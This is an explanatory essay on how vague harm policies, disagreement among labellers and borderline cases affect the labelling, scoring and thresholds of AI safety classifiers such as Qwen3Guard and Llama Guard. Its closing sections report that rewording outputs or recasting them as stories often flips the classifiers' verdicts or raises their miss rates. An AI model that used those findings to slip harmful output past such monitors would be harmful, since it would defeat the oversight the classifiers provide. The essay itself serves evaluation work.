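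Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argues that rejecting tolerance, the obvious response, does not by itself solve the paradox. A good solution should also describe what happens in the middle of the series and explain why tolerance looked so convincing. Graff later suggested that people who compare two very similar cases treat them as the same because telling them apart is not worth the effort. If so, labellers who see neighbouring door sentences side by side will probably give them matching labels more often than labellers who see them separately.

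### A boundary that nobody can find

According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, "injury" has a sharp boundary, but people cannot know where it is. Perhaps a force of 87 newtons injures the fingers and 86 does not. People's use of the word determines the boundary, but nobody can survey all of that use or work out how it determines the boundary.

Williamson also explains why looking harder would not help. Someone who can't reliably tell 87 newtons from 86 may call 87 an injury and be right, but only by luck, since the same person would have said the same about 86. Knowledge therefore requires a margin for error:

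if someone knows that *N* newtons injures, then *N* − 1 newtons injures too.

Because 86 newtons does not injure, nobody can know that 87 does.

This theory keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The main objection is that ordinary usage is hard to believe capable of fixing a boundary to the nearest newton. The rule that turns usage into a boundary also seems unknowable, because we could recognise the right rule only by checking that it gives the right boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's supporters find it counterintuitive.

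If Williamson is right, every output has a correct label, and a harm score can be the probability that "harmful" is correct. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be at any whole number from 41 to 140 newtons. Fifty of these 100 possible boundaries are at or below 90, so the output with 90 newtons should score 0.5.

However, nobody could check that score, because nobody knows which outputs near a hidden boundary really are harmful. A developer can test whether the score predicts labels, which are evidence of how people use the word "harmful", but that is a more modest claim than saying it predicts harm.

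### Many acceptable boundaries

Under Kit Fine's 1975 theory, known as supervaluationism, the way people use "injury" allows many sharp definitions, none better than the rest, so the word has no hidden boundary. A statement containing the word is true if it is true under every acceptable sharp definition, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

With the same 100 possible boundaries, "40 newtons injures" is false on all of them and "140 newtons injures" is true on all of them. "90 newtons injures" is true on 50 and false on 50, so it is neither true nor false. Tolerance is false because a single newton makes the difference on every possible boundary, although which newton it is depends on the boundary.

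The main objection to that last step is that it makes "there is a greatest harmless force" true, although "this is the greatest harmless force" isn't true of any particular force. Similarly, "90 newtons either injures or does not injure" is true, but neither half of the sentence is true on its own. Supporters reply that a sharp boundary would have to be in a particular place, and under their theory there is no such place. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe accepts these odd results because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

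On Fine's theory, a borderline output has no correct label until somebody makes the policy more precise. A labeller who marks the output with 90 newtons "harmful" is choosing a definition, so collecting more labels can't bring the classifier closer to the truth. The developer could still calculate the share of acceptable definitions under which the output is harmful, which is again 0.5, but this number is not the probability that a label is correct.

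Some combinations of verdicts are wrong however the definition is made precise. If 90 newtons counts as an injury, so does 120. A classifier that flags 90 newtons and passes 120 is therefore wrong, even though neither verdict would be wrong by itself. A developer can test for such reversals before the policy team decides where the line goes.

### Degrees of injury

Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh proposed that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the degree of truth of "a force of *N* newtons injures" is 0 up to 40 newtons, then rises by 0.01 per newton until it reaches 1 at 140. At 90 newtons, it is 0.5.

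A standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz gives the degree of a conditional whose first part is truer than its second:

degree of "if A, then B" = 1 − (degree of A − degree of B).

Between 40 and 140 newtons, each extra newton lowers the degree of truth of "this does not injure" by 0.01, so each step of the tolerance premise is true to degree 0.99. This explains why every step seems acceptable, even though a hundred steps lead from a completely true statement to a completely false one.

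Critics ask what could justify giving a pinch a degree of exactly 0.50 rather than 0.47. There may not even be a single scale, because injuries differ in pain and duration as well as force. A brief, sharp pinch, for example, is not clearly more or less of an injury than a long, dull squeeze.

In most versions of the theory, degrees also combine differently from probabilities. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. At 90 newtons, "the door injured him and did not injure him" then has a degree of 0.5, whereas a contradiction always has a probability of 0. Dorothy Edgington's version avoids this result by combining degrees like probabilities.

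A harm score could in principle measure the degree of injury, and 0.5 would then express no doubt at all. But the usual training does not produce such a score. If labellers mark a share *q* of a certain kind of output as harmful, a classifier that gives those outputs the score *s* has an average loss of

−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*),

which is smallest when *s* = *q*. The classifier therefore learns how often labellers choose "harmful", not how bad the injury is. If they all agree that a small bruise is an injury, a small bruise and a crushed hand should both score close to 1. A developer who wants a score for severity has to collect ratings of severity.

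Even then, a language model might make too few distinctions. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku had to turn vague intensity words into numbers. The model kept the broad order of the words but lost the finer differences between them. The experiment covers only one model and has no human results for comparison.

### The borderline region has vague edges too

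The figures of 41 and 140 newtons are more precise than the way people actually use the word. When it is unclear which forces injure, it is usually also unclear where the unclear cases begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning.

Higher-order vagueness is awkward for Fine's theory because "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague. A boundary at 39 newtons seems hardly less acceptable than one at 41. It is equally awkward for theories that use degrees of truth, which seem to require a lowest force at which "this injures" is no longer completely false. Williamson can treat the edges of the borderline region as further boundaries that nobody can locate, though this means believing in even more hidden boundaries. Some philosophers have argued that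 higher-order vagueness is incoherent. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, replies that they confuse it with a different kind of borderline case.

A developer who adds a borderline category, whether as a third label or as a band of scores for human review, therefore replaces one vague boundary with two. Someone still has to draw sharp lines, but their exact position may matter little if they are set by comparing expected losses, because the two choices near a line then have almost the same expected loss. Suppose again that a miss counts as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 0.2, so that review begins at a 1% chance of harm. Passing an output with a 1.2% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.24, only 0.04 more than reviewing it.

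### What a score of 0.5 can mean

The same curve of scores fits all three theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this kind of curve with the word "tall". If the threshold for a tall man varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm exceeds it with a probability of 0.5, and a man of 185 cm with a probability of about 0.84. These numbers could equally represent uncertainty about one hidden threshold, shares of the acceptable thresholds, or degrees of tallness.

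The reading matters a great deal for the 60 door sentences. Suppose they all describe the same event and score exactly 0.5, and that passing a fully harmful output incurs a loss of 20.

| Meaning of 0.5 | The 60 sentences | Cost of passing them all | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier does not recognise a clear case | all harmful or all harmless | 1,200 or 0 | more training data |
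| The sentences may be on either side of a hidden boundary | all harmful or all harmless | 1,200 or 0 | a decision, since nobody can find the boundary |
| Half of the acceptable definitions count them as harmful | no correct label yet | depends on the definition chosen | a more exact policy |
| They are harmful to degree 0.5 | all half harmful | 600, if cost is proportional to degree | nothing, as the score is already right |

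If 1,200 and 0 are equally likely, the average loss is also 600. A developer who cares only about average loss can therefore use the same threshold for a probability and for a degree, as long as the loss from a false flag shrinks in proportion. A developer who wants to avoid a very bad result can't treat them alike, because only the probability carries a risk of losing 1,200.

Before blaming the policy, a developer should look for facts that would settle the case, because calling a question indeterminate too early ends useful inquiry. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage, even though the question may seem indeterminate.

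### Is the uncertainty in the classifier or in the world?

These readings help settle the disagreement over Redwood's advice to label outputs scored just past the threshold instead of at 0.5. One reader who preferred 0.5 argued that either somebody gets hurt or nobody does, so the correct score is always 0 or 1, and any uncertainty is in the classifier, not in the world.

Another reader replied that errors matter only when they put a score on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, raising an injurious sentence's score from 0.009 to 0.011 prevents a miss, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing because the filter rejects the sentence either way.

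Information theory gives the first reader some support. A yes-or-no label with probability *p* of being "harmful" provides on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information.

If the scores are calibrated, a label provides an expected 1 bit of information for a sentence scored 0.5 and only about 0.07 bits for one scored 0.009. But that information is not always about harm. A classifier that has seen too few sentences about doors learns something from the label, whereas if the policy is vague, the label may record only how one labeller happened to decide.

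The claim that the world contains no uncertainty is also of limited use. It is false on Fine's theory, because some outputs have no correct label, and even if Williamson's theory makes it true, the labeller still doesn't know the correct label. Redwood's yes-or-no training labels don't show that every case had a definite answer, because the team counted "Unsure" as injurious.

The second reader is right about the direct effect of changing one score, but training on one output also changes the scores of others, as the first reader pointed out. Labeling "The door closed on his fingers", which scores 0.5, might raise the score of "The gate swung shut on her hand" from 0.005 to 0.02 and so prevent a miss. A third reader calculated that labels near the threshold are best if each one shifts scores only slightly, but acknowledged that this calculation leaves out what the classifier learns about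 other outputs. Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment, so it remained unclear how far such learning spreads.

The best choice of outputs to label therefore depends on the purpose and on why an output scores 0.5. Labeling outputs that score just below the threshold is good for finding harmful ones the classifier misses. Labeling outputs that score around 0.5 can be good for training if the cases are clear to people. For vague cases, the developer should first decide what the policy means.

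A very cautious filter can avoid many of these decisions. With a threshold of 0.01, it rejects the output with the pinched finger whether or not a pinch counts as an injury. The remaining difficult outputs are those where it is unclear whether there is even a hint of injury.

### Drawing a precise line

Judges have long had to apply vague rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, which belong to the core of the meaning of "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars belong to what he called the penumbra, where the rule's wording does not settle the answer and a judge has to choose. A reviewer deciding whether a pinched finger is an injury has to make a similar choice.

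Lawmakers can leave borderline cases to judges or write a more exact rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off. A broad standard adapts more easily to new circumstances, but people may apply it inconsistently. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. Most AI policies have no comparable court to correct them, which He, Nadeem and colleagues argue makes vague wording riskier.

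A developer could replace "injury" with "damage that leaves a mark for at least ten minutes". Users could then predict the verdict more easily, and labellers who knew the facts would usually agree. But some verdicts would be arbitrary, since a mark that lasts nine minutes is hardly different from one that lasts eleven. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that precision can bring its own arbitrariness, so a more exact rule is not always fairer.

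The ten-minute rule is stipulated rather than discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that stipulating an answer can replace the original question with a different one. Suppose somebody asks whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Defining "decapitate" as "remove a head" answers a different question that uses the same words. Similarly, a classifier that perfectly follows the ten-minute rule detects only ten-minute marks. That may be enough for a filter, but a researcher who reports the share of "harmful" outputs should state the rule along with the result.

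A more exact policy can also require facts that the text does not contain. "The door closed on his fingers" does not indicate how long any mark lasted, so the ten-minute rule turns a vague case into one with missing context. The policy then needs a default for texts that leave the fact out, such as Redwood's instruction to use the most natural reading. A rule about the words used, such as "flag only if the text mentions pain, damage or treatment", would be easier to apply, but it would not flag Redwood's story in which a gunshot "had the effect that you'd expect".

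Even when the policy is vague, the classifier's threshold draws a sharp line between some nearly identical outputs. Users cannot tell from the policy where that line falls.

### Measuring how much room a rule leaves

Recent experiments by He and colleagues measured how often language models disagree about what a rule requires. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude, then asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

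The models usually interpreted rules broadly, but most of them interpreted a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other forms of harm narrowly. A developer who replaces the model behind a classifier may therefore change what the policy means in practice without editing its text.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. They first told the five models how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as reading it narrowly or following its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most or nearly most without these instructions. How much the instructions reduced disagreement depended on the rule and the strategy.

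Rewording the rules had a larger effect. One model acted as 12 interpreters by applying each of the 12 strategies in turn, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. The team tested the results on 5,000 conversations. For example, "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" became a rule that responses must not promote or condone those things. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

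Much of that drop may have come from responses that have nothing to do with torture. A strict interpreter could say that a cake recipe breaks the original rule because it does not oppose torture. The new wording removes this source of disagreement because it only requires that a response not promote torture, and a cake recipe plainly does not. It does not clarify which treatment is "degrading", because that word remains in the rule. Most of the people who checked the selected wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can shift the meaning and that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

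Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure that separates two sources of ambiguity. Raters answer two questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater's verdict is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 for someone who answers both questions with "no" or both with "yes". If the average verdict is *m*,

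ambiguity of the policy for this case = 4*m*(1 − *m*).

Suppose ten raters consider the pinched finger. If all ten give 0.5, the ambiguity is 1, and all of it comes from individual raters who can't tell what the policy implies. If five answer "permitted" and five answer "prohibited", the ambiguity is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters. A clearer sentence in the policy may be enough in the first case, while in the second somebody probably has to choose between two readings that people hold with confidence.

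Asking people about every case is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had language models invent the cases and simulate the raters. They tested this on 20 versions of a university speech policy, after 30 people had applied each version to 20 real campus controversies. The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the policies. This correlation is moderate and comes from a single subject area, but it was well above the correlation for asking a model how ambiguous each policy was. Judging particular cases seems to reveal problems that are hard to notice from a policy's wording alone.

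Dong and colleagues examined whether vague policies win support from people who disagree about the details. In public consultations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, they found no reliable sign that more ambiguous proposals won support from both opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, fewer participants strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, while opposition hardly changed. The results are correlations based on simulated raters, and none of the proposals was a policy for a classifier. Still, they give a company little reason to leave "injury" undefined in the hope of satisfying both those who want pinched fingers flagged and those who do not.

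## How should outputs that people disagree about be labelled and scored?

Labellers will disagree about some outputs even when the policy is well written, and the developer has to decide what to record for those outputs. In the door example, that decision alone can make the classifier's miss rate anything from 0% to 60%.

### How much do labellers disagree?

How often labellers disagree depends heavily on which outputs they see, as the gap between Redwood's ordinary and adversarial examples showed. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, and any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled BeaverTails. This extrapolation from models to people is supported by earlier findings that people disagree about safety more than models do.

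The 2023 DICES dataset shows human disagreement in unusual detail because 123 people rated each of its 350 conversations. The users in these conversations were trying to provoke a chatbot, and the raters had to judge only the chatbot's replies. For each rater, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a few simple rules that predict the rater's labels from a conversation's content, such as a false claim together with a change of subject. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

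Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them. Better training could correct the misunderstanding, but somebody has to decide what the policy means to resolve the other objections.

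Raters' judgements sometimes differed by social group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the chatbot's response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups also had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had passed, so a majority vote can hide a group's view. However, these are selected examples from many comparisons on only 350 conversations, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education causes the differences.

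Labellers may also be thinking of different victims. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rated AI-generated images, found that groups differed in how harmful they considered the images and in the gap between their ratings of harm to themselves and harm to others. It is unclear whether the groups had different "others" in mind. Instructions that specify whose safety counts might therefore reduce disagreement, but neither study tested clearer instructions on human labellers.

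The closest evidence comes from language models, and it is mixed. In the experiment by He and colleagues, rewording greatly increased agreement between model interpreters. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 harm classifiers in *BELLS-O*. They gave four language models a one-line instruction to classify requests as harmful or not, and the models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 95.5%. A longer instruction that listed 11 kinds of harm narrowed the range to between 84.5% and 93.6%, but it made three of the models less accurate and improved only the weakest.

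### What each option does to the door family

Suppose 55% of labellers would call "The door closed on his fingers" harmful, the rest would call it harmless, and rewording the sentence would change nobody's mind. As before, a threshold of 0.55 catches the 40 clear injuries and lets every version of this sentence through.

| Option | Labels for the 60 sentences | Miss rate | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
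| Majority of three labellers | about 34 harmful, 26 harmless | 46% | clear cases that labellers occasionally get wrong |
| Expert ruling | all harmful or all harmless | 60% or 0% | a vague policy |
| Share of votes | each 0.55 harmful | 45% | text with two readings |
| Third label | all disputed | 60% or 0%, depending on how disputed outputs count | missing context, or customers with different policies |
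| Exclusion | none | 0% | tests of clear cases only |

A majority vote works well when the answer is clear and labellers make occasional, unrelated mistakes. It suits the sentence about broken ribs, where only the classifier is unsure. It works badly for the door family. If three different people vote on each sentence, the chance of a "harmful" majority is

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.57.

About 34 sentences would then be labelled "harmful" and 26 "harmless", although they all mean the same thing. A classifier could match these labels only by luck or by memorising them.

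Using more labellers per sentence makes the majority labels more consistent but hides the disagreement. With 123 labellers per sentence, as in DICES, a majority would label about 52 of the 60 sentences "harmful". A classifier trained on those labels would learn to give a score of about 0.87 to text that 45% of labellers consider harmless.

An expert ruling gives the whole family one label. This works well when the policy is vague, because more votes can't settle a question the policy leaves open. The expert should also add the reason to the policy, so that labellers can apply it to the next family. But an expert who lacks context, such as the rest of the story, is guessing like everyone else. Experts also aren't neutral. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters who objected to a change of subject had a point, even though the experts had ruled the other way.

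The share of votes preserves the disagreement. The developer can then score the classifier by the squared difference between its harm score and each vote. If a share *q* of labellers choose "harmful", a classifier with the score *s* has an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*²,

which is smallest when *s* = *q*. For the door sentences, a classifier that scores them 0.55 has a penalty of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.99 has a penalty of 0.44. If the developer had recorded a plain "harmful" label, the penalties would be 0.20 and almost zero, and the overconfident classifier would look better.

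This option suits ambiguous text, since the share of votes for "harmful" roughly matches the share of readers who will take the harmful meaning. Three votes per sentence allow only four possible shares, but pooling them across the family gives 180 votes. The pooled share is accurate to within about seven percentage points if 180 different people cast those votes, but it reflects only three people's opinions if the same three label every sentence. If some labellers misunderstood the task, the share mixes their mistakes with real differences of opinion.

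### Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a series of guard models that label content "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on context, or that may be acceptable in some applications but not others. Few of the 1.19 million training examples had this label at first, so the Qwen Team used an automatic method to create more.

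Several language models first voted on whether each unlabelled example was safe or unsafe. The team then split the data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones, so that one became stricter than the other. Both models labelled the second half, and every example they disagreed on became "Controversial". The team repeated this with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to correct labelling errors. The report is inconsistent about which mix makes a model stricter, but the method only requires that the two models differ in strictness.

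The label therefore marks examples whose classification depends on which data the model was trained on, whether or not people would disagree about them. It could also miss a group of similar examples that people do disagree about. If the team split the data at random, each half would contain about 30 door sentences, all labelled harmful. Each model would have trained on near-copies of the sentences it had to classify, so both would probably classify them as unsafe.

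A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which counts "Controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. The table gives the F1 scores of the version with 8 billion parameters.

| Test set | Requests, strict | Requests, loose | Outputs, strict | Outputs, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | – | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | – | – |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | – | – |
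| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | – | – |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| SafeRLHF | – | – | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | – | – | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | – | – | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Think (reasoning models) | – | – | 84.0 | 83.3 |

On requests, loose mode does much better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode on Aegis. The guard is the same in both modes, so the people who labelled these sets probably applied different policies. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets were labelled to allow borderline requests, on the expectation that the answer would be safe, while others were labelled to block them at the start. A guard may therefore score low on one of these sets only because it follows a different policy. The choice of mode matters less for outputs, where the largest gap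 is 6.3 points.

The report's headline average of 90.0 for requests uses whichever mode did better on each test set. Averaging the table's scores separately for each mode gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, which is closer to what a developer who chooses one mode in advance can expect.

In a version with 4 billion parameters, adding the third label lowered the average score on requests from 85.8 to 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. For requests, then, the benefit came from matching the mode to the policy, not from better detection. On outputs, strict mode raised the average slightly, from 82.2 to 83.1.

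*OpenGuardrails*, which presents a rival guard model, criticises the "Controversial" label for grouping all uncertain cases together, so that a developer must accept or reject them all. A customer who wants to flag disputed violence but allow disputed politics can't do so with a single setting. The paper instead proposes selectable harm categories and an adjustable threshold.

Critics are right that the "Controversial" label mixes different kinds of doubt, and results from Waibl and colleagues support them. They tested Qwen3Guard only on content they considered clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The larger guard caught 95.8% of the harmful outputs in strict mode and 88.8% in loose mode, so it labelled 7% of them "Controversial". It gave the same label to 12.6% of harmful requests. Some of these cases may reflect different policies, because BELLS-O treats academic dishonesty as a harm and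 Qwen3Guard's policy doesn't list it. Others are probably clear cases that the guard failed to recognise.

However, the proposed alternative has much the same weakness, because a harm score doesn't show why an output is borderline either. A threshold therefore also treats outputs that are borderline for different reasons the same way. Selecting categories helps, but Qwen3Guard names a harm category too, and a developer could probably use it to treat disputed violence and disputed politics differently. *OpenGuardrails* also argues that Qwen3Guard's probabilities are unsuitable for setting a threshold, but in the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's scores ranked outputs well despite being poorly calibrated.

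A third label for disputed outputs is most useful if the developer records why each output has it. A reviewer can then look for the missing information when the reason is "missing context", and the policy team can make a decision when it is "policy unclear". People will still disagree about which outputs are disputed, because the third label's boundary is also vague.

### The same images under five policies

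Some apparent disagreement comes from people applying different policies, and separate labels for each policy can remove it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a test with such labels. It contains 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe image and a version with the harmful part edited out, which people labelled under five policies. The most permissive policy allows everything, so 0% of the images are unsafe under it, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. These two policies are deliberately counterintuitive, and two of the others are closer to common norms.

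Models had difficulty applying policies that differed from their usual standard of harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, correctly labelled only 47% of the images safe under the policy that allows everything. Ordinary training on that policy's labels then made it call every image safe under all five policies.

The scores also need care, because F1 depends on how many images are unsafe. Under the strictest policy, a model that flags every image would score

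2 × 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) = 0.74.

None of the 11 models in the main comparison reached that score, although a model that Piao and colleagues trained on the strictest policy's labels scored 0.84. A developer comparing policies should therefore report the miss rate and false-flag rate for each policy.

All 60 door sentences could be harmless under one customer's policy and harmful under another's. If each policy is clear, the developer can store both labels and doesn't need a third label. This requires an extra round of labelling for every policy, and it doesn't help when people disagree about what a single policy means.

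### Leaving disputed outputs out of the score

At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier in the door example classifies 1,040 of 1,100 outputs correctly, or 94.5%. If the developer leaves the 60 door sentences out of the scoring because labellers disagree about them, accuracy rises to 100% and the miss rate falls from 60% to 0%, but users still see the same outputs.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, keep disputed cases out of the main score but report them separately. Their test, BELLS, grades requests to chatbots and not outputs. Its 990 direct requests are divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and two safety experts had to agree on the borderline and harmful ones. BELLS also includes disguised versions of the requests, and the main score is

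¼ × (share of disguised harmful requests caught) + ¼ × (share of direct harmful requests caught) + ½ × (1 − false-flag rate).

BELLS leaves borderline requests out of this formula and separately reports the share of them that each classifier flags, which Mariaccia and colleagues interpret as a measure of "moral conservatism". This is useful because two classifiers with the same main score may treat disputed requests very differently. But the borderline group contains different kinds of requests. One asks where to get a free copy of Adobe Photoshop, which may involve breaking the law, and another asks how the chatbot feels about abortion, which is controversial but hardly harmful.

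BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, also grades outputs and leaves out borderline content. Qwen3Guard's strict mode flagged none of the benchmark's 300 harmless outputs and caught 95.8% of the harmful ones. A developer shouldn't expect similar results on traffic that contains many borderline outputs.

It is reasonable to exclude disputed outputs when measuring a classifier's performance on clear cases, as long as people identify the disputed outputs without seeing the classifier's scores. A developer who instead excludes every output scoring between 0.46 and 0.54 removes the outputs the classifier is most likely to get wrong, including any clear injuries it failed to recognise.

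The developer can also show how much the disputed outputs affect the error rates by counting them all as harmful and then all as harmless. At a threshold of 0.55, the miss rate is 60% if they count as harmful and 0% if they count as harmless. At 0.45, the miss rate is 0% either way, and the false-flag rate is 5% if they count as harmful and 10% if they count as harmless. The error rates at the lower threshold therefore depend much less on how people settle the dispute.

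### Labelling a family once

A developer can avoid contradictory labels by having people label one door sentence and copying the result to the other 59. This also saves work, since three votes on each of the 60 sentences would take 180 judgements.

Copying changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose the case is clear and each labeller is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong 10.4% of the time, so separate votes would produce about six wrong labels among the 60. Copying the result of one three-person vote gives the same average number of errors, but about one time in ten, all 60 labels are wrong. If 15 people vote on the one sentence instead, that risk falls to 0.4%, and the developer still needs only a twelfth as many judgements as with separate votes.

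Extra votes don't help if most labellers share a misunderstanding, and they help little if opinion is closely divided. With a 55–45 split, a majority vote of 15 labellers would still pick the minority view 35% of the time. In that case, it is better to use an expert's ruling or the share of votes as the label.

Copying can also mislabel a sentence that doesn't belong in the family, such as "The door nearly closed on his fingers". A reviewer who checks five of the 60 sentences at random has only an 8% chance of finding this one. A reviewer should therefore skim the whole family before copying a label, which is quicker than labelling every sentence because they only have to notice differences. Searching for words such as "nearly" and "not" can help.

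Waibl and colleagues copied the labels of their harmful outputs to reworded versions. One language model wrote 1,000 harmful responses, and another reworded them to remove the first model's recognisable style. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the results. They report that rewording occasionally changed the meaning but kept the harm or made it worse, because cautious phrases disappeared. Rewording one of their requests similarly changed hiding "true income sources" to "money laundering". Losing a cautious phrase matters little when the original is clearly harmful, but it could change whether a borderline output counts as harmful. Rewording can also remove the harm, as probably happened with some of the paraphrases GPT-3 wrote for Redwood.

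Identical sentences may need different labels if their contexts differ. "The door closed on his fingers" may describe an injury in one story and a harmless stunt with a foam door on a film set in another. The developer should therefore copy a label from one output to another only if both mean the same thing in the same context.

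## Must near-identical outputs get the same verdict?

Outputs that state the same facts in the same context should get the same verdict, because the policy gives no reason to treat them differently. But a classifier can't give all similar outputs the same verdict, because small changes can add up to the difference between harmless and harmful. Current harm classifiers often give different verdicts even when the facts and context are the same.

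### How often does rewording change a verdict?

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos measured how often six guard models produce label flips, which are changes of verdict between two outputs that mean the same thing. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and reworded each answer several times. It then discarded the rewordings it judged to mean something else. The study counted an answer as flipped if at least one of its remaining rewordings scored on the other side of a 0.5 threshold.

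The table shows the share of answers that flipped, grouped by the harm score of the original. The study itself reports safety scores, which are one minus the harm score.

| Guard model | Original scored 0.75 or higher | Original scored between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original scored 0.25 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
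| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips are common for scores near the middle because a small change is enough to cross the threshold. Flips among high-scoring answers are more worrying. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that the guards rated harmful with high confidence had at least one rewording that the same guard passed.

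A flip doesn't show which verdict was wrong, because it only compares the guard's verdicts with each other. Some of the confident flags were probably false alarms caused by a quirk of phrasing that the rewording removed. For example, one guard gave a harm score of 0.02 to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.59 to the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations".

The flip rates are worst-case counts, so they exceed the chance that a single rewording changes the verdict. If each set held ten rewordings that flipped independently, a 16% chance per rewording would produce Llama Guard 3 8B's 83%. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few answers, since five flips among six answers would give the reported 83.33%.

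The rewordings are a weak point. Pinneri and Louizos tested the checking model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. At its standard setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of 4 or more. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 7% of the similar pairs.

Some recorded flips may therefore be correct responses to a change of meaning or tone. In the study, Llama Guard's harm score rose from 0.50 to 0.98 when a sentence saying that some people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" was reworded as "They should go back to their own country". The rewording is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a hate speech policy could reasonably treat the two sentences differently.

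### Style, apologies and repeated runs

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, reduced this problem by having people relabel the rewritten texts. A language model rewrote each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as a list, as a news report and as a story. The new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of the responses in every style.

Turning the responses into stories changed the error rates of the four harm classifiers more than turning them into lists, which had only a small effect.

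| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-flag rate, original | False-flag rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the classifiers passed more harmful responses and flagged fewer harmless ones when the text read like a story, so the style worked much like a higher threshold. Llama Guard moved slightly the other way. The test is small, and WildGuard's higher miss rate comes from only five more misses. Comparing error rates can also hide changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Still, a developer who filters fiction shouldn't rely on error rates from plain answers.

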